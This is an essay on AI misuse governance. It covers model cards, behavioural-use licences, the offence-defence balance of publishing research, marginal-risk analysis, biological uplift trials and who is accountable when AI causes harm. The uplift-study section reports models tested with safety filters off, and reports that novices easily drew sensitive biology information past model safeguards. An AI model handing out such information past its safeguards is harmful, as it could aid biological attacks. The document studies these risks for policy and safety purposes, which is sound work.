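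General-purpose models are also harder to measure. Mitchell and colleagues could report how often the detector mistook an older man's face for a smiling one. No single error rate can describe a model that translates recipes, drafts contracts and writes computer code. Even if the developers test a hundred tasks, a customer may fine-tune the model for another one, and the original results may no longer apply.

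### What developers wrote

Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing open models, labels each model's description page a "model card" but does not check what the page contains. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) assessed 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies against 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the original proposal. More than half described intended uses, but only 32% mentioned situations in which people should not use the model. While 35% included some discussion of bias or ethics, fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave measurements. These scores are generous, because one vague sentence was enough for a "yes". On average, the Hugging Face cards were about as informative as GitHub descriptions that did not claim to be model cards.

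Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used software to examine every model card that was on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 had cards, and these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in 74% of the cards and the limitations section in 17%. Of the completed sections on uses, 8% covered what Liang and colleagues called "misapplications", a category that included malicious use. Hugging Face had found in its own research that the sections on uses and limitations were the hardest to write.

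In an experiment by the same group, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models that the group left alone. Developers who want more downloads therefore have a practical reason to write a card. But the experiment did not measure whether people used the models more appropriately, which was the purpose of the warnings.

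Gao and colleagues' figure of 21% for warnings of malicious use or misuse probably overstates how common such warnings are, because they started with 2,347 documents but analysed only those that discuss ethics. Most of the warnings were short bullet points. About 63% concerned harmful or offensive content and 18% disinformation. Practical measures against misuse were rarer, but the developers of Bark, which generates speech, also released a program that detects audio made by Bark. This could help victims of faked voices in a way that a written warning in the model card could not.

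Newer studies give higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. However, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes coverage of misuse and out-of-scope use as sporadic. Documentation may have improved since 2022, but these samples are small and the researchers chose and scored their cards differently, so the figures do not show a reliable trend.

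For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 for safety-related words. All but two models had a card, and about 75% of the 500 had documentation containing at least one such word. Terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared for 256 models, and terms related to harmful bias for 183. Neither of the sample cards from 2018 mentioned weapons, so the safety community's concerns had by then entered the practitioners' format. However, a keyword count cannot distinguish a careful test from a disclaimer, and Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections did little more than say that a model might produce harmful content.

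### Turning the warning into a licence

A developer who wants more than a warning can put the out-of-scope list into the licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed this as a way to make responsible use legally enforceable. A behavioural-use licence lets people use, and often adapt, a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, based the restrictions in its licence on its model card.

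*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven such licences and sorts their restrictions into 22 kinds. Some forbid misapplication, such as giving medical advice with an unaccredited system, and others forbid malicious use, such as spreading malware. The licences also restrict military surveillance and predicting who will commit a crime, which an army or a police force might buy a model specifically to do. They therefore cover harmful intended use, which the O'Reilly and DrivenData checklists leave out.

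Adoption was fast at first. McDuff and colleagues found these licences on 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24% in January 2024. They attributed the rise to prominent models, such as Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM, and to projects derived from them. A later study by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), put the share at 12%, against 62% for ordinary open-source licences. The number of models with these licences had still grown, from about 42,000 to nearly 80,000, but the number of other models had grown faster. Some developers also dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

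Enforcement is the main weakness. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that companies had suspended some accounts, but that no model's creator had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. They thought Stable Diffusion was a perfect test case, because licences for such image generators almost always prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people were making them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models, but the models' creators did not.

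Henderson and Lemley doubted that the creators would win. Such a licence normally relies on copyright, but a model's weights may be too functional, or involve too little human authorship, to qualify for copyright protection. A contract might still bind someone who agreed to it, but not a stranger who later gets hold of the model's output. They preferred that legislators decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, partly because private restrictions can also discourage honest research and competition.

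Many developers undermine their own restrictions. By definition, open-source licences cannot prohibit particular fields of use, so a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with them. Chae and colleagues cite Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19% of their sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most of the models under a permissive open-source licence and does not mention the policy in their model cards. The documentation for 21% of the 500 models referred to a use policy.

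Restrictions can also disappear as people pass a model on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the applications that programmers built with them, and found that 35.5% of these model-to-application steps replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift as people adapted models into new ones. When compliance is essential, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends adding a contract or controlling who can download the files.

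A restriction may still influence a hospital or an insurer, whose lawyers would rather avoid a dispute even if the clause might fail in court. It is much less likely to influence an anonymous harasser. Developers would also struggle to detect violations, since available tools can sometimes show that a program contains a particular model but not what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues called tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking".

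### The case for starting a discussion

DrivenData presents its ethics checklist, deon, as a way to provoke conversations, and states that data scientists should not settle ethical questions alone. Madaio and colleagues thought that the greatest benefit of an ethics checklist might be prompting a discussion that would not otherwise take place. It would therefore be unfair to judge a checklist by whether it stops a criminal, since it can still help people raise concerns. An engineer who would hesitate to tell a manager that a product is dangerous may find it easier to point out that the team has not yet answered item E.4.

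The evidence that this happens is encouraging but limited. For *Brokering Ethics*, a 2025 study, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions published by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The page gave people with different jobs a common vocabulary and helped them agree on what a project needed. But it came with little guidance, and whether anything changed afterwards depended heavily on individuals. Seven interviewees worked for the institute and most of the others were enthusiasts, so the study may well have missed teams that filled in the page and forgot about it.

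Model cards can serve the same purpose if developers write them early enough. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that displays the sections of a card beside the code while a data scientist is working on the model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those who saw the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. Bhat and colleagues concluded that documentation was usually an afterthought outside the laboratory.

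In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write model cards for 48 popular models from the models' papers and files. Of these cards, 26 were entirely correct, and most of the errors in the rest were minor. Generated cards would help users who currently get none, but developers would no longer have to think about misuse themselves. The generated text also matched the human-written cards less closely in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

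## Adversaries, the offence-defence balance and marginal risk

Safety researchers usually began with something an AI system could do, then asked who might use it to do harm, what those people wanted, what they were able to do and what currently stopped them. Security specialists call the answers a threat model. For example, fraudsters would like to phone a company's accountant in the chief executive's voice, but few of them can do a convincing impression. A safety researcher assessing a program that imitates voices would ask what happens when all of them can. A model card for the same program would start with the people it was made for, such as patients who have lost their speech, and might mention fraud briefly near the end.

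### Three ways AI changes threats

In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues started from six properties of AI that matter for security. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve good or bad ends. For example, a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can repeat the task many times. It may also do some tasks better than anyone can. AI lets people act anonymously and at a distance from their victims. New methods spread fast, since researchers publish their code and others reproduce many algorithms within weeks. Finally, AI systems have unsolved weaknesses of their own.

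The report concluded from these properties that, if nobody built adequate defences, existing threats would expand, new threats would appear, and the typical character of threats would change.

The main example of expansion is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a personal message, often posing as a friend or colleague. It works better than crude mass emails but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and quantity. If software does the research and writing, more people can attempt the fraud, each can attempt it more often, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort. The attacker may not need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues also thought that anonymity and distance would make some people more willing to attack.

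New threats come from AI doing things that people cannot, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and from weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use. If one server controls many robots, a single successful attack on it could make them all fail together.

The report predicted that attacks would change in character, becoming more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI. In a fictional scenario that combines several of these changes, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins the robots that clean a German ministry, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes beside her. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, but get no further.

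Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to copy methods from computer security, a field with much more experience of handling knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders. Their suggestions included red teaming, in which friendly experts play the attacker, and responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. They also suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it.

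### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

AI researchers also borrowed computer security's strong tradition of openness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought they had done so too quickly. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its policy an experiment in responsible disclosure, and its critics also used the language of computer security. A University of Washington team defended publishing Grover, its fake news generator, on the grounds that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

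Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such arguments hold. They looked only at deliberate harm and set aside the general benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security.

A publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard of it from other attackers. They must also be able to use it, which depends on whether they read and understand research and whether they have the money, equipment or practical skill it may require. Research on defence can help them too, because someone who knows how a detector works can learn to evade it.

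The people who gain most from published research are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release. A new idea is most useful to highly skilled attackers who could not quite have thought of it, while finished code is most useful to less skilled ones. Trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

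For defenders, too, it matters whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. A warning helps little if everyone already knows about the danger. Three more factors apply only to defenders: how many extra people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Disclosing software flaws favours defenders on nearly all of these factors. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers could also quite easily have found the flaw themselves. Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to give up master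 keys. Disclosure is even less useful to defenders in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the weaknesses exploited by much AI misuse are more like flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software, which can be patched. AI imitates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cited thieves who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The thieves exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and cannot be patched. Warning the public about fake text also has a drawback, since people may start to distrust true text as well.

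They doubted that automatic detection, the usual answer, would be enough. When Grover's developers filtered its articles with a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everybody's calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that defenders of online platforms often need published research less than attackers do. Facebook employs many AI researchers, who could probably work out a new method themselves. A hostile state might manage it too, but most fraudsters could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

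Shevlane and Dafoe's argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and it is more convincing for some kinds of AI than for others. It fits voice cloning very well. It fits models that find software flaws less well, because defenders can patch the flaws. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own reasoning, openness should protect people better in that case.

A developer can also try to tilt the balance towards defence by choosing who gets a tool. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested preparing defensive tools before a release and circulating some knowledge only among scientists. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* later made "trusted access" for qualified defenders the first part of its plan to protect people from biological threats.

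### Marginal risk in six steps

By early 2024 the argument over release had moved from research papers to the weights of large general-purpose models, often called foundation models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complained that people on both sides rarely specified what they were comparing. They proposed assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The baseline might be an older technology, such as web search, or a closed model that people can use only through its owner's interface. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, notes that an earlier policy brief by members of the group had proposed the same two baselines.

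The method has six steps and comes from threat modelling in computer security. Kapoor and colleagues worked through it for two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
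| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist; people made over 100,000 images with one bot |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, pay for reports of flaws and use several layers of protection | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users can tune open models to depict a particular person, and several real incidents show harm |
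| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Models also help defenders to find flaws and analyse malicious software | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can act against specially tuned versions and the images |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them | Models already released will stay in use, and images can spread on small or encrypted platforms |

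They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The judgement about software flaws, made in early 2024, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The judgement about sexual images did not depend on any forecast, and it concerned a harm that needs no expertise and that data ethics practitioners had worried about for years. This suggests that the method does not inevitably favour exotic dangers.

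Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Six were incomplete, and four of those, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study had shown that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study could still be right. They thought much of the disagreement over open models arose because researchers had analysed different steps.

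They also listed some limits of the method. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release anything. And it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, because the first step is to name a danger.

### A worked example

To illustrate how the parts fit together with invented numbers, suppose that without a certain model, attackers attempt some kind of fraud 200 times a year and 5% of attempts succeed. With the model, they make 300 attempts and 6% would succeed, but defenders also use the model and stop a third of those that would have succeeded.

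| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 300 |
| Success rate before new defences | 5% | 6% |
| Frauds before new defences | 10 | 18 |
| Frauds that defenders stop with the model | 0 | 6 |
| Frauds that remain | 10 | 12 |

The marginal harm is 2 frauds a year. Someone who counted every fraud that involved the model might report 12, and someone who ignored the defenders would report 8. If the defenders stopped half of the 18 frauds instead of a third, 9 would remain, one fewer than without the release. The release would leave the number of frauds unchanged if the defenders stopped just over 44%.

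Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts. At the old success rate, 300 attempts would have produced 15 frauds, while 200 attempts at the new rate would have produced only 12. But most experiments measure how well people do once they have decided to try. How many will try is harder to study, and it depends on more than whether a model is public. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's largest open model on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. An easy interface also brings in attackers with few technical skills, even if the model behind it is closed.

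The same comparison applies to the defenders' share as to the attackers'. If defenders could have stopped those 6 frauds with some other tool, stopping them does not count as a benefit of the model.

### What the uplift studies measured

Researchers use uplift studies to try to measure part of the marginal risk directly. They give some people an AI system, give others only the existing alternatives, and compare how well the two groups do at a harmful task or a harmless substitute. Most public studies have been about biology, where the safety community feared the worst outcomes.

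*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND in January 2024, had 12 teams of three people plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the feasibility of the plans on a nine-point scale. According to the results quoted in the LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with four teams in each group, only a very large one would have been. Mouton and colleagues thought that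 differences between the people in the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions in sessions of up to five hours. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half only the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The experts may have gained more partly because OpenAI gave them a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

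OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the results would have been significant without a statistical correction, and asked whether significance was the right test. It is a poor test when the harm could be enormous, because a small study may miss a real effect. OpenAI was also unsure how large an increase would be meaningful.

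Both studies tested planning and knowledge on paper. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

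Hardly anybody finished the core tasks: four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, and usually got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or doubling it.

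The trial was the largest of its kind, but it was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the much smaller rise from 5% to 6% in the worked example. No laboratory could run a trial that large, so uplift studies can rule out large effects but not small ones that would matter across many attempts.

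On computer-based tasks, the effect of language models was large enough to detect in a small study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

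Manual skill is probably part of the reason that models helped so much on screen but so little in the laboratory. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for people learning to handle cells. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently incorrect. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of what held the novices back in 2025 may therefore be gone, though only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads to more success.

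Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. This group is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

Companies run their own trials before releasing models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two trials from 2024 and 2025 in which Anthropic found no significant uplift or no evidence of any. It also lists a trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. The figure for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Zhang and colleagues say such results contributed to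 Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

### The moving baseline

The early studies compared access to a model with access to the internet, but that comparison is becoming artificial because a real attacker in 2026 would have both. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on their participants' devices and network, and Zhang and colleagues had to keep their control group from seeing the AI summaries in Google's search results.

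Developers have begun to use other models as the baseline instead. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested whether its unreleased model Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. This comparison is useful for deciding on one release, because an attacker without Beam can still use Kimi K3, but it does not show how risk builds up over successive releases. Suppose ten models come out in turn and each adds 2 frauds a year to the 10 in the worked example. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal harm of 2, while the total rises to 30.

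Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows baselines other than the latest model, including hypothetical ones, so a developer could report the harm a model adds both to a world with existing models and to a world with none. A developer about to release a model needs the first figure, which measures what the release would change, while a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or fraud prevention needs the second, which measures the total.

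Shevlane and Dafoe gave a stricter answer to the problem of small steps. Researchers often argue that their paper adds little to what is already public, or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would rule out both arguments and have researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Developers could then no longer justify releasing a model by pointing to the one released before it.

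This works well for setting a norm that many people might follow. It is less persuasive for a laboratory whose rivals are certain to publish, because holding back would then deprive the public of the model's benefits and prevent hardly any harm. But whether rivals publish is partly up to the laboratory, and if every laboratory treats the others' releases as inevitable, none has a reason to hold back.

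### Harm without an attacker

Data ethics practitioners complained instead that a threat model needs an attacker. Like the 2018 report, the later frameworks mostly left out organisations that cause harm without meaning to. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so their analysis would not cover a family whose welfare payments stop because of faulty software.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that their framework could also cover misapplication by users who are negligent or who put other goals first. These users would take the place of attackers, and researchers would ask whether publication makes such use more likely. The remedies would differ, because when a technology does harm by accident, its makers can often fix the technology itself. For instance, they might delay releasing a text generator that produces racist sentences until they have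 corrected it.

Marginal risk can also be calculated when there is no attacker. A welfare agency could find its software's marginal harm by subtracting the number of families its clerks wrongly refuse from the number the software wrongly refuses. In some cases the result would be negative. When practitioners review such software, they may report its error rates without those of the people it replaces, and the safety researchers' habit of asking "compared with what?" would improve their reviews.

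Harmful intended use is harder to fit into the offence-defence framework, because people disagree about what counts as harm. It can also be unclear who is the attacker and who is the defender. A police force that identifies everyone at a demonstration may well call itself the defender, and a company offering trusted access to defenders might include it. The demonstrators have no software patch to install and rely instead on courts, elections and the press, which Shevlane and Dafoe's account of how solutions spread leaves out.

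## Who acts: developer, customer, attacker or model

When an AI system does harm, "who acted?" can mean who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, or who should answer for it by apologising, paying compensation or facing punishment. Writers on AI discuss all three questions as agency, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to recognise her. The engineers who had turned off the emergency brake could have prevented her death, and perhaps the safety driver, who had been looking down, could have too. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts that within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

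### Where each community looked

Data ethics practitioners usually focused on the organisation that built, bought or deployed the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), written for British policymakers, starts from the view that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities for addressing risks. DrivenData's checklist also addresses the organisation, though it assumes that its people act in good faith. Practitioners tended to give the same answer to all three questions. A welfare agency whose software wrongly stops a family's payments has caused the harm, could have prevented it with better tests, and owes the family the missed payments and an apology.

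Safety researchers were more likely to give different answers to the questions of who would cause harm and who should prevent it. They expected the harm to come from an outside attacker, as in the 2018 report on malicious use, or from a model that nobody could control, but they expected laboratories to prevent it. The 2023 pause letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), addressed its demand to the laboratories and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Safety researchers said less about who should be held responsible afterwards, perhaps because the disasters they feared would leave little to compensate.

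A safety researcher who described a model as acting was usually talking about causes, but a data ethics practitioner could misread this as excusing the company that made the model.

### Does an artificial actor hide the people behind it?

The letter calling for an AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the risks of large language models. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. But they objected to its talk of imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary of their reply, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations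 deploying automated systems".

The argument behind this complaint has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People decide how to build, sell and run an AI system, and their decisions shape what it does.
2. After something goes wrong, the press and the public look for a culprit, and they tend to settle on whoever or whatever was closest to the harm.
3. If people describe the system as an actor, it becomes a possible culprit and draws attention away from those who made the decisions.
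4. A machine cannot pay compensation or go to prison.
5. Therefore, describing the system as an actor helps the people responsible to escape.

Elish gives good evidence for the first two premises. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver in a collision, but here blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology.

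One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The managers had known about clogged pipes for weeks but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error.

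The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, faced a similar problem. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the fault in the sensors and begun replacing them on other planes.

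In these cases the public blamed a person and thought well of the machine, so they do not support the third premise. Elish also describes a case in which the press did blame the machine. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents, which the *New York Times* attributed in a headline to a "Computer Mistake". Yet many people sued the manufacturer, and investigators had already found it at fault when the story ran, nearly two years after the first overdose. People can evidently blame both a computer and its maker.

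The worry still has some basis. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how accountability for AI fails, includes cases where organisations shift blame onto the AI as a "quasi-actor" and others where they shift it onto end users. But whether they succeed probably depends on how easily outsiders can see who made the decisions. For example, the families at a radiation clinic could identify the manufacturer from the name on the machine.

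### Is only the user responsible?

Some developers deny responsibility by describing their software as too passive to be blamed for anything. Widder and colleagues heard this repeatedly from members of an open-source face-swapping project. The 11 interviewees were all men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience. They argued that tools are neutral and that technical progress is inevitable.

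The interviewees assumed that a tool can serve good or bad ends and that the user chooses between them. One man compared the project to a paint manufacturer, whom nobody would blame for an offensive picture. But a tool's design makes some uses easier than others. Another interviewee admitted that a built-in filter would stop many of the people who wanted to make pornography, because they weren't interested in how the software worked and only very good programmers could remove the filter.

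Their next premise was that the developers could not control what users did. The project's licence allows any use, and changing it would require the consent of many anonymous contributors, but one of the leaders who complained about this had helped choose the licence. The leaders also had more influence than they admitted, since they banned people who asked for help with sexual deepfakes. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the program's automatic crash reports. He tried not to notice these uses because he needed the reports to improve the software.

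The last premise was that somebody else would have built the same thing. When a leader discussed the project's likely use in an attempt to influence an election, he said that the people behind the attempt would otherwise have used another program. This is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of making an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as possible. If the project achieves that aim, some people will make deepfakes who otherwise could not have. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to such excuses also applies, because every developer of face-swapping software can point to the others.

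Even if all the premises were true, it would not follow that only the user is responsible. A pharmacist who sells a suspicious amount of poison to a stranger shares the blame for the poisoning, even if the stranger could have bought the poison at another pharmacy.

The free software movement argues, more convincingly, that restrictions would not work. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that prohibit torture, because it thinks nobody could enforce them. It also fears that if every developer added a different ethical condition, from bans on war to bans on meat production, people would turn to proprietary software. Someone who accepts all this can still think that developers should consider what a new feature will make easier.

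Outside pressure influenced the project more than arguments about responsibility did. After the press associated the project with pornography made without consent, Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its page behind a login. The project's leaders publicly stated which uses were acceptable, and adopted a code of conduct so that GitHub would remove the login. One of them said he would not feel particularly bad about a use he disagreed with, but it would bother him if a video went viral with the project's name attached. Widder and colleagues chose this project because its developers were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so developers elsewhere may well be less careful.

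### Somebody else's module

Developers at companies can often choose their customers, but many believe responsibility lies elsewhere. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI. They included employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals, four university researchers, and seven open-source contributors. All but one identified as men.

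Widder and Nafus found that their interviewees agreed AI could cause harm, but almost always thought preventing it was someone else's job. They traced this view to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that programmers can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity saves a lot of time, but it also allows each programmer to treat the people who will use the software, or be harmed by it, as someone else's responsibility.

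People furthest from the finished product found it easiest to disclaim responsibility. One compared himself to a man who makes the equipment that makes pipes, some of which become gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the supply chain had assembled a translation system from existing parts to demonstrate its speed and accuracy. He did not take full responsibility for the parts, because others had made them, and he left the client who would deploy the system to deal with any bias in the translations. At a company that sold virtual reality software to defence customers, a technical lead knew roughly what the product was for. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him ignore some of the social questions.

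Checklists and model cards did little to fix this. They require a developer to connect a technology with its eventual use, which modular work discourages. Some interviewees could not answer the questions, and one had no time in his week for ethics. Teams often passed this work to contractors, including writing a first model card. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to carry information between organisations, but these engineers saw it as paperwork to complete before they could release their code.

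Several interviewees had prevented harm. One woman's company received a request to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw that the working day ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that the software would report a worker's rest as idleness. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into face recognition (identifying whose face it is). Someone could still have trained a recognition model, but with more work.

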